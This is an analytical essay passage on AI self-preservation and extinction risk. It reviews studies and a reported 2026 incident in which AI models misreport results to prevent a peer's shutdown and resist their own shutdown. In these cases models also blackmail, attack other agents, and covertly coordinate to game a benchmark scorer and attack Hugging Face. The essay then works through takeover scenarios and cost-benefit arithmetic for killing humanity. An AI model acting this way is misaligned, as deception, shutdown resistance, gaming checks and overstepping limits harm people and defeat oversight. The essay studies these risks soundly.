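*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a simulation in which carrying out a task could kill the agent. Each language model controlled an agent on a 30-by-30 grid. Agents used energy as they moved, gained it from food and died when they ran out. The prompt explained these rules but did not tell the agents to survive.

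In one experiment, researchers prompted an agent to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. They warned the agent that it would have to cross a poisoned area and would die soon after stepping into it. In a control version, the path was safe.

| Model | Compliance on the safe path | Compliance with poison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
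| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models put survival ahead of the task, but the poison threatened the task as well. Even the three models that always complied got only about half as far north as they did on the safe path, so an agent that entered the poison may have had little chance of reaching the treasure. A model that cared only about the treasure might have held back because it thought the task was impossible. The two explanations would be easier to separate if the agent were certain to collect the treasure but would die afterwards.

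The experiment was also small. Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number of trials, but their reported percentages and error ranges fit six per condition. With six trials each, chance alone would produce a difference as large as six successes against two (100% against 33%) about 6% of the time. Three models showed this drop, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it, but the 33% figure is imprecise.

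In another experiment, the agents had no task to protect. Two of them stood side by side with little energy and no food within reach, and the prompt listed killing another agent for its energy as an available action. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and both Gemini models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83% of trials.

Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's earlier attacks may have reflected a genuine survival instinct, because the model became less aggressive when told it was playing a game. But the model could equally have been playing a desperate survivor before and a friendlier character afterwards. They trace the survival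 behaviour to the human writing that the models learned from, which makes it hard to distinguish instinct from role-play.

### Protecting other models

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested whether eight models would act to prevent another model's shutdown. They told each model about its past work with a "peer" model and gave it a job such as grading that peer, where an honest grade would lead to the peer's shutdown. All eight sometimes misreported results or otherwise acted to prevent the shutdown, although nobody had asked them to protect the peer. The models did so more often when the peer had been cooperative, at rates of up to 99%.

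Unlike most of the others, Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do work that would lead to a peer's shutdown, according to Kahn. It called the shutdown unethical and said the peer deserved an appeals process.

The models neglected their assigned task to save the peer, so protecting that task can't explain these results. Their own survival also wasn't at stake in this part of the study. Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models do this. The possibilities include role-play, imitation of patterns in the training text, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve other models.

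The forum post *Peer Preservation in LLMs* reports a replication with five of the models, which found the same general pattern. In four models, the replicators also replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and they found no significant difference between protecting an AI and protecting a person. This counts against the idea that the models were showing loyalty to other AIs. It also suggests that they had picked up some regard for people, or at least for characters who are people, which one would not expect if training had left them wholly indifferent to us. This is only partly reassuring, because the models expressed that regard by deceiving the person they worked for.

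Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of the peer protection. The replicators examined cases in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 had protected a peer, and in 99% of them its written reasoning mentioned the conflict with its instructions and included a justification for its choice. However, another AI model classified the reasoning, and a model's written reasons may not be what caused its behaviour.

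Models also acted to prevent their own shutdown more often when a peer was present. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro did so in 1% of trials without a peer and in 31% on average with one. Yang found larger effects in a separate experiment, described in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, where mentioning a peer raised the rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash.

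A strong and settled wish to live should have appeared even without the peer. In Potter and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash gave a different reason for staying on, saying that its shutdown would leave the peer without a partner. Taken at face value, this means the model valued its survival as a means to the peer's good. In the break-even model, adding a peer gives the agent more to lose from a shutdown, which raises V. But a prompt about a trusted partner also encourages the model to tell a story about loyalty.

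The exact percentages may not last. The replicators' results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original results by more than 20 percentage points. The original team also got different results when it repeated its tests of that model with the same set-up, possibly because Google had changed the model.

### Calm conversations and settled agents

The nearest thing to a quiescent state in a language model comes from conversations between two copies of Claude with no set task. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), which describes the model's abilities and test results, reports that the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence in 90–100% of these conversations. They then tended to move on to gratitude and spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, and some trailed off into emojis or blank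 messages. Something similar happened within 50 turns in about 13% of tests that gave the model a task or role, including harmful ones.

This gives some support to the idea that a trained mind can drift towards stillness without anyone planning it. But the copies had little else to do, and nobody threatened to interrupt them, so the conversations don't show whether they would have resisted. Human writing also contains plenty of spiritual dialogue, and two copies responding warmly to each other could steadily push a conversation in that direction. Claude Opus 4, the model that was serene in these conversations, was also one of the models that blackmailed the executive in *Agentic Misalignment*.

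In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, when food was plentiful and the population had reached its limit, agents running on GPT-4.1-mini mostly stayed where they were, while agents running on GPT-4o kept exploring although they had enough food. The agents that stayed resemble satisficers, but food kept growing back where they settled. The experiment doesn't show what they would have done if someone had tried to take that place from them.

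### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can exploit weaknesses in software. During the test, about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and did real damage. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

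OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had been given tasks that were impossible because of an unintended flaw in the benchmark, so they tried to get the automated scorer to accept a false solution. They wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had arrived at their answers, and wanted to know more about how it worked. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer, rather than to steal the answers.

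That explanation does not involve a wish to keep running. Some agents joined experiments that could make them fail their own task, to gather information for the group. The risk-takers included agents that thought they had already spoiled their chances, and these may have concluded they had little to lose. Others were still trying to get a passing score, which fits the task explanation.

Agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, so the incident does not look like a simple misunderstanding. This makes Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment, where clear instructions were enough, less reassuring, although an explicit order not to attack anyone might have stopped more of the agents.

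The work also didn't depend on any one agent. The agent that set up the main message board passed its notes to a later agent with the same task. The others came to treat this later agent as the first one's successor, and it then coordinated hundreds of agents. This resembles goal survival, in which a project continues under a different process, but it doesn't show that the original agent cared whether the project continued without it.

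The investigators couldn't read all of the about 1,300 very long transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. Their data also lacked a small part of the agents' activity, which means a few agents could have had other motives.

One of the investigators calls the incident a major warning in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence. A commenter there suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator had become useful for that. If so, the persistence that companies want from their agents was enough to cause harm.

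### From present models to a superintelligence

Studies give conflicting evidence on whether self-preservation becomes stronger or weaker as models improve. In the treasure experiment, Masumori and Ikegami found that larger models were more willing to risk death for the task. In their experiment without food, however, GPT-4o and the Gemini models attacked, while the smaller GPT models never did. In the replication of the peer study, which tested five sizes of the Qwen model, larger ones generally protected their peers less, though the decline wasn't steady. Longer reasoning increased peer protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2.

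Tests may also become less informative as models get better at recognising them. Chin reports that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it reasoned as if the situation were real rather than a test. A superintelligence would presumably be far better at telling the difference, so its compliance in tests might not show how it would behave outside them.

Present models would also gain little by resisting. Chin says that Palisade's researchers think current models can't plan well enough on their own to carry out a serious self-preservation strategy. A superintelligence with the same goals and regard for instructions might resist where current models comply, so compliance by a weak system is only limited evidence about a strong one. Misbehaviour by today's models is also limited evidence, because later training may remove its causes. A superintelligence should also misread instructions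 less often, which would remove one cause of resistance, but any conflict between its goals and a shutdown would remain.

The experiments give critics of Yudkowsky and Soares some support. A tendency to resist shutdown that changes greatly with one extra sentence or the mention of a colleague doesn't look like a deep wish to live, so it seems reasonable to describe many present models as indifferent to survival as an end in itself. But the same models sometimes resist shutdown to finish a maths problem or help a partner, so they are not fully indifferent. A better test for a future system would give it a long, unfinished project and vary what happens to the project after the shutdown. If the system accepted shutdown only when a capable successor would take over, that would suggest it valued survival as a means to finishing the project. If it still resisted when it believed the threat was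 real and the successor was equally good, that would be much stronger evidence that it valued its own existence.

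## What each case implies for human extinction

An AI that would let anyone switch it off might still kill everybody before anyone does, while one that fights to stay on might do people little harm. How much an AI's will to survive matters depends on its other goals, its power and what it still needs from people. Extinction here means the death of every human being. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this separately from the collapse of civilisation, which some people could survive.

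### Four AIs with no concern for people

Imagine four superintelligences that give human lives no value for their own sake, but differ in how they regard their own existence.

An AI that values survival as an end in itself can never finish securing it, because something might still destroy it tomorrow. People are an obvious danger to it, since they control its power supply and could build a rival. It also always has a reason to gather more resources for spare computers, energy stores and defences. But attacking people is risky, because a failed attack might lead to the AI's own destruction. If hiding, bargaining or leaving Earth looked safer, it would do that instead.

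Another AI wants to calculate as many digits of π as possible, and values its survival only because nothing else would calculate as many. It has the same reason to remove people who might switch it off. It would also have a reason to harm people even if its survival were not at stake, because they use land and energy that could go into calculation. It would avoid anything that put the calculation at risk. It would let people replace it with a successor that would calculate as many digits, but it would still want the successor to have the land.

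If this AI builds automated plants that will keep calculating equally well without it, its survival no longer helps achieve its goal, so it becomes fully indifferent to shutdown. It would no longer have a reason to defend itself, but it would still take land and energy for the plants if it could, and it would stop people from closing them.

Full indifference makes an AI harmless only if it wants nothing more done. An AI that wanted a million digits, has delivered them and doesn't doubt the result has no reason to harm anyone. Critics who hope that an AI indifferent to itself would be safe are right only if the AI is idle in this way, not if it has merely made itself replaceable.

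An AI that wants to end needs few resources, but it may harm people if they refuse to switch it off. As with shutdown-seeking AI, threatening them might be the quickest way to get switched off. How much harm it would do depends on what it wants to end. If it only wants its present process to stop, people can satisfy it by giving it an off switch. If it wants no copy of itself ever to run again, it has a reason to erase the backups and perhaps to stop anyone who could train it again. It might also want others to end, like Metzinger's benevolent superintelligence, which would prefer humanity to end too.

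### Routes to extinction

Some of the ways in which an AI could cause extinction require it to last, and others don't.

| Route | What has to keep running | Would an AI fully indifferent to itself still have the motive? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking energy and materials | Machines that use them, with or without the original AI | Yes, if its goal is unfinished |
| Removing people who could switch it off | The AI itself | No |
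| Removing people who could stop its project or build a rival | The project | Yes, if its goal is unfinished |
| A single destructive act | Nothing, if the act is enough | Yes, if the deaths serve its goal |
| Harm as a by-product | Industry, until people can no longer live on Earth | Yes, if its goal requires the industry |

A single destructive act seems the natural way for an AI with no interest in its own future to cause human extinction. Suppose the AI's only goal is that no road accident ever happens again. Human extinction would achieve this permanently, without anyone having to guard the result, so the AI could perish along with us and its goal would still be met.

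But a single act would probably not kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes how his team examined three threats that an AI might exploit. They studied whether it could cause extinction and left aside whether it would try. Some people would most likely survive even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought that engineered pandemics could kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

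Vermeer concludes that an AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that pose the threat, the ability to hide its actions and get people to help, and the ability to keep operating without human support. The last is a problem for an AI that doesn't plan to outlive its attack, because someone or something would have to deal with the survivors. The third threat the team studied, certain industrial gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide, may be an exception because the gases stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years and would go on doing damage after the AI had gone. But producing enough of them would be a huge project that the AI would have to hide from international monitoring.

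Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that people would probably not regain control once they had lost it, so an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plan. This is a good answer if the AI, or something that shares its goals, lasts that long, but it doesn't apply to an AI that acts once and stops.

Vermeer also says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. That counts against the idea that one careless mistake by an AI could kill everyone, but the team studied three familiar threats, not an economy of machines that kept growing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that people are now causing a mass extinction of other species without intending to. If machines covered the Earth in factories and power stations, they could drive us extinct over decades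 without anyone planning it.

### Why self-preservation worries Bengio and his colleagues

Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern machine learning, and his colleagues think that a general-purpose agent driven to preserve itself may be especially dangerous. They expect this drive to arise mainly because survival is useful for almost any other goal. They add that people who would be happy to see AI replace humanity, or who want a more human-like companion, might build it in deliberately.

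They argue that an AI with a strong goal of self-preservation has to avoid being turned off. To be more certain of that, it may try to end its dependence on people and then make sure that they can never disable it. In the extreme case, it would eliminate all people, because that would guarantee that they posed no further threat.

An AI that was still too weak to do this would have reason to hide its goals and seem to share ours until it was strong enough. But Bengio and colleagues say that if it knew a new version was about to replace it, it might act against us even without being sure that its plan would work. If the plan had a 5% chance of success, an AI that expected to grow stronger would do better to wait, but one that would be wiped tomorrow would gain nothing by waiting and might try it anyway. A fully self-indifferent AI would not be under this pressure unless its replacement threatened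 its project.

The last step of the argument is the weakest, because an AI capable of killing everyone could probably also protect its computers in other ways, such as by disarming people or moving out of their reach. Killing everyone would remove the threat completely, but an AI would choose that only if the small risk left by those other measures mattered more to it than whatever the killing would put at stake. An AI that values its own survival above everything else might kill everyone to remove even that small risk.

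Bengio and colleagues would prefer to avoid building superintelligent agents at all, rather than make agents that are indifferent to their own survival. They propose building a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals in the world. This would address the other routes to extinction as well as self-defence, if such a system could be built and stayed free of goals.

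### What an AI still needs from people

An AI's wish to survive can also protect us. An AI runs on electricity and computer chips, and people currently operate the power stations, mines and factories that supply them. As long as that is true, an AI that killed everyone would soon stop running.

Suppose an AI values its continued operation at 100. If it leaves people alone, there is a 30% chance that they will shut it down, so leaving them alone has an expected value of 70. If it kills them while it still depends on them, it has only a 10% chance of keeping its computers running, so killing them has an expected value of 10, and the AI is much better off leaving them alone. But once robots can run the whole supply chain with 95% reliability, the expected value of killing people rises to 95, and killing them becomes the better option. In general, this AI gains by killing people once the reliability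 of its machines exceeds its chance of surviving alongside people. If people had only a 1% chance of shutting it down, its machines would have to be more than 99% reliable before it gained by killing them.

The example leaves out less drastic options, such as taking control of the off switch, and the effort of killing people, which would make the AI even more reluctant to do it. But it shows why this kind of protection may be temporary. Bengio and colleagues compare the protection to that of prey whose predator would harm itself by hunting them to extinction. They think invasive species, which don't need the native species they outcompete, are a better comparison for AI, because companies design AI systems to do the things that people do now.

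An AI's dependence on people would not protect everyone, even while it lasted. An AI that needed engineers and miners would have no reason to protect people who contributed nothing to its supplies. It could also use the people it depended on to gain more power. Bengio and colleagues suggest that it might covertly influence leaders, pay individuals or companies to do tasks for it, or hack critical infrastructure.

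An AI indifferent to its own end lacks even this reason to keep people alive. It would still want human workers to live if its project depended on them, just as the π-calculating AI would want somebody to repair its plants. But an AI that could achieve its goal with one final act, such as the one that wants to prevent road accidents, wouldn't need the power to stay on afterwards.

### Threats to switch it off

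People could also try to deter an AI from attacking them by threatening to shut it down if it did. Let G be what the AI would gain by attacking, W what it would lose if people shut it down, and r the chance that they would succeed. The threat deters the AI if rW is greater than G. With G = 20 and r = 0.3, the four kinds of AI respond differently.

| The AI's attitude to its survival | W | rW | Does the threat deter it? |
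|---|---|---|---|
| Values it for its own sake | 100 | 30 | Yes |
| Values it as a means, with no successor | 100 | 30 | Yes |
| Values it as a means, with a successor that would do 90% of the work | 10 | 3 | No |
| Fully indifferent | 0 | 0 | No |
| Wants to end | −100 | −30 | No, the threat makes attacking more attractive |

A good successor makes an AI less likely to resist shutdown, as the break-even model showed, but it also makes the threat of shutdown less effective.

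People could threaten something other than shutdown. The fully indifferent AI might hold back if people could destroy its automated plants, and an AI that wanted to be shut down might behave if people would keep it running for misbehaving. Such threats require people to know what the AI values, which is hard if training leaves it with strange goals that nobody can identify.

Deterrence also fails against an AI that values its survival once the AI becomes strong enough. If r falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the expected loss in the first row drops to 10, and the AI attacks. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about two countries with nuclear weapons. Peace is stable while each knows that the other could destroy it, but not if one finds a way to destroy the other with high certainty. They expect any deal between people and a self-preserving AI to last only until the AI can take over.

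If the critics' hope is correct, the danger therefore differs in both timing and size. While AIs still need people and fear retaliation, one that values its own survival has more reason to behave than one that doesn't. Once it no longer needs people or fears retaliation, it loses those reasons for restraint but still has a reason to get rid of us, whereas an AI indifferent to its own survival would need some other reason.

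### What it would cost to spare us

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no interest in us would not leave us alone, because it would have uses for whatever we need. If it enclosed the Sun to collect sunlight, the Earth would freeze even if the AI took nothing from the Earth itself. Extra energy early on might help its probes reach galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries those galaxies out of range. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car and which remain because some people like having them around.

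An obvious reply is that the solar system is large and the Earth is small. Yudkowsky (2024) answers it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* by working out how much sunlight the AI would give up. The share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as its orbit:

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d².

With an Earth radius R of 6.4 million metres and a distance d of 150 billion metres, this fraction is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. The same fraction of the $170 billion that Yudkowsky gives as the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French businessman, is about $77. Arnault can easily afford to send you $77, but he won't do it unless he wants to.

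Yudkowsky also doubts that people could buy the sunlight. A superintelligence could probably produce more of what it wanted with the Earth's sunlight than we could. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but that result applies when each country keeps its land and workers. It doesn't follow that the stronger country gains more by trading with the weaker one than by taking its land.

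In a comment on Soares's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agrees that an AI would lose something by sparing us, but thinks the main point is how little it would lose. He guesses that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more on protecting the environment and on many other things they care about only a little. So even a very weak preference for or against our survival would matter more to the AI than the resources.

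Yudkowsky's figure of one part in 2.2 billion falls within Christiano's range, so they hardly disagree about how much an AI would give up by sparing us. An AI that gave our survival a millionth of its total concern would value it about 2,000 times more than the lost sunlight. An AI that gave it no weight would take the light, however little it was. An AI with a slight wish to be rid of us would give up a little to kill us. Yudkowsky accepts that the outcome depends entirely on whether the AI wants us to live. He notes that human bodies use about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

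They disagree about whether an AI would have such a preference. Christiano thinks there are many plausible ways for an AI to care slightly about the civilisation that created it, because the process that forms preferences is messy. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, once it is very capable and has reflected on its values, is almost as hard as giving it good goals. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care about something resembling people, but he expects that it would then replace us with a version that suited it better, which he counts as killing us. People who wanted to preserve nature might similarly redesign it to remove the suffering of wild animals.

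Current models give Christiano's view some support, because they absorb a good deal of human concern from their training data, and some have protected people as readily as they protected other AIs. It is unknown whether this concern would last as a system became far more capable. Soares's argument is sound for an AI that is utterly indifferent to us, and he says in the comments that he meant to show only that. The argument works as a forecast only if an AI really would be this indifferent.

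Christiano also thinks AI is more likely to kill us for other reasons than as a side effect of not caring about us. AIs at war with one another might seize resources from people, because getting ahead by a few days could win them a much larger share of the future. A fairly weak AI might kill many people during a takeover, because it might have to carry out its threats or have no other way to control people. Or an AI might want something specific that conflicts with our survival, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre.

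This disagreement affects how much an AI's attitude to its own survival matters. If Soares is right about what would kill us, it matters very little, because an AI that would let anyone switch it off could still build machines that took the sunlight. If Christiano is right, much of the danger comes from AIs whose enemies could still defeat them. An AI with no wish to survive would then have one less reason to fight, though it might fight just as hard for its project. Soares doesn't expect long wars over resources, because he thinks a single AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage.

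Estimates of how deadly an AI takeover would be are guesses. Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at closer to 50% than to 99%. Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* first gave a 50% chance that a takeover by a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone if it did. Together these imply about a 33% chance of extinction given such a takeover. The commenter later lowered the 50% to 20%, which would reduce the chance of extinction to about 13% if the two-thirds estimate stayed the same.

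### The objection within the case for doom

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the case for doom to two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

They use "destroy" to mean extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, or a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. They then describe four ways humanity could survive, any one of which would be enough. Scientific barriers might prevent AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us, or people might ban the research. If neither happened, powerful AIs might have goals that don't lead them to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable the ones whose goals do.

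The objection from indifference challenges only the second premise. An AI without a wish to survive has one less reason to destroy us. If its goals were dangerous anyway, people might find it easier to disable, because it would not resist shutdown for its own sake. Suppose, for illustration, that powerful AIs exist, that half of them have dangerous goals, and that people fail to stop half of those. A quarter of them would then destroy us. If indifference to shutdown halved the failures, the figure would fall to one in eight. But Cappelen and colleagues want protection that lasts for thousands of years, and even a 0.1% chance of failure each year adds up to about a 63% chance of at least one failure over a thousand years.

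They point out that humanity doesn't need saintly AIs to survive. "AI indifference" would be enough, by which they mean that an AI has no wish to destroy us, even as a means to something else. This is far more reassuring than the indifference Soares describes, in which the AI places no value on our lives but may still find our deaths useful.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that we can count on AI being indifferent in their sense. Companies want AI workers that promote one firm's interests against another's, so they will build AIs that conflict with some people. Even AIs without such goals would compete with us for scarce resources and might resist our attempts to control them. If an AI were indifferent in this sense, developers would try again to build one they could exploit. Current training methods also give little reason for confidence. Indifference to its own survival would weaken an AI's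 resistance to control, but would not reduce its competition with us for resources.

Svarc replies in *Defending Alignment* that these arguments show at most that there would be conflict, not that the conflict would destroy us. Countries pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others and often come into conflict, but nobody concludes from that alone that they will wipe out humanity. That conclusion would also require a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of the leaders who control them.

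Like Thorstad, Svarc argues that power can be useful to an agent without being worth every sacrifice. He thinks Cappelen and colleagues need the much stronger premise that, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI's best chance of achieving everything it wants is to pursue power even if that destroys humanity. They don't defend this premise, and he finds it implausible because an AI might also want to defer to people or avoid violence. He also says that the developers who would go back to work have much stronger reasons to avoid building an AI that wants to destroy us than to avoid building one that ignores us.

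Svarc is right that the stronger premise needs a defence and a mechanism, but his comparison with countries is less convincing. A country consists of people and depends on them for taxes and soldiers, so it could not outlive them. An AI that had replaced human workers would not depend on people in this way. Soares and Yudkowsky also try to supply a mechanism. They argue that if an AI has no preference that counts against our deaths, even a tiny gain in energy is reason enough to cause them. So the disagreement is about what goals training gives the AI, and the AI's attitude to its own survival doesn't settle that.

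### Would a withdrawn AI leave us alone?

Cappelen and colleagues give two examples of an AI that might coexist with us. One studies obscure mathematical questions, and the other explores space and leaves humanity behind on Earth.

An AI devoted to mathematics is safe for humans only if it wants limited resources. The AI that wants as many digits of π as possible would take all the energy it could get. One that wanted to prove a particular theorem might need only a single data centre, or it might keep adding computers until it found a proof.

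Yudkowsky considers an AI with very modest needs, which escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. He expects the company that built it would call this a failure and build another AI. He also thinks training AIs for harder problems makes them less easygoing. In a 2024 hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model, the software it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a weakness in the test system, started a new copy of the software and made it output the answer.

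He also doubts that many superintelligences would be content with so little. An AI with a hundred unplanned goals would probably have at least one it could always pursue further with more energy. If each goal independently had a 5% chance of being open-ended in this way, the chance of at least one would be over 99%. But the AI might also have a goal that favoured keeping people alive, and since sparing us would take so few resources, that could be enough to save us.

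The explorer could have a reason to kill people despite leaving. Even if it took the materials and energy for its journey slowly or from somewhere else, the people it left behind could build a rival, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than monitoring them.

A commenter disputes that, and estimates that several superintelligent guards for every human would take far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. If so, an AI that wanted to withdraw could do so without killing us, but it would have to leave guards behind. Humanity would live under permanent supervision, and whether Cappelen and colleagues would count that as survival depends on how much freedom people had left.

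An AI that wanted nothing further would not need guards or energy, so it would not endanger anyone. But it also would not protect people from the next AI that somebody built.
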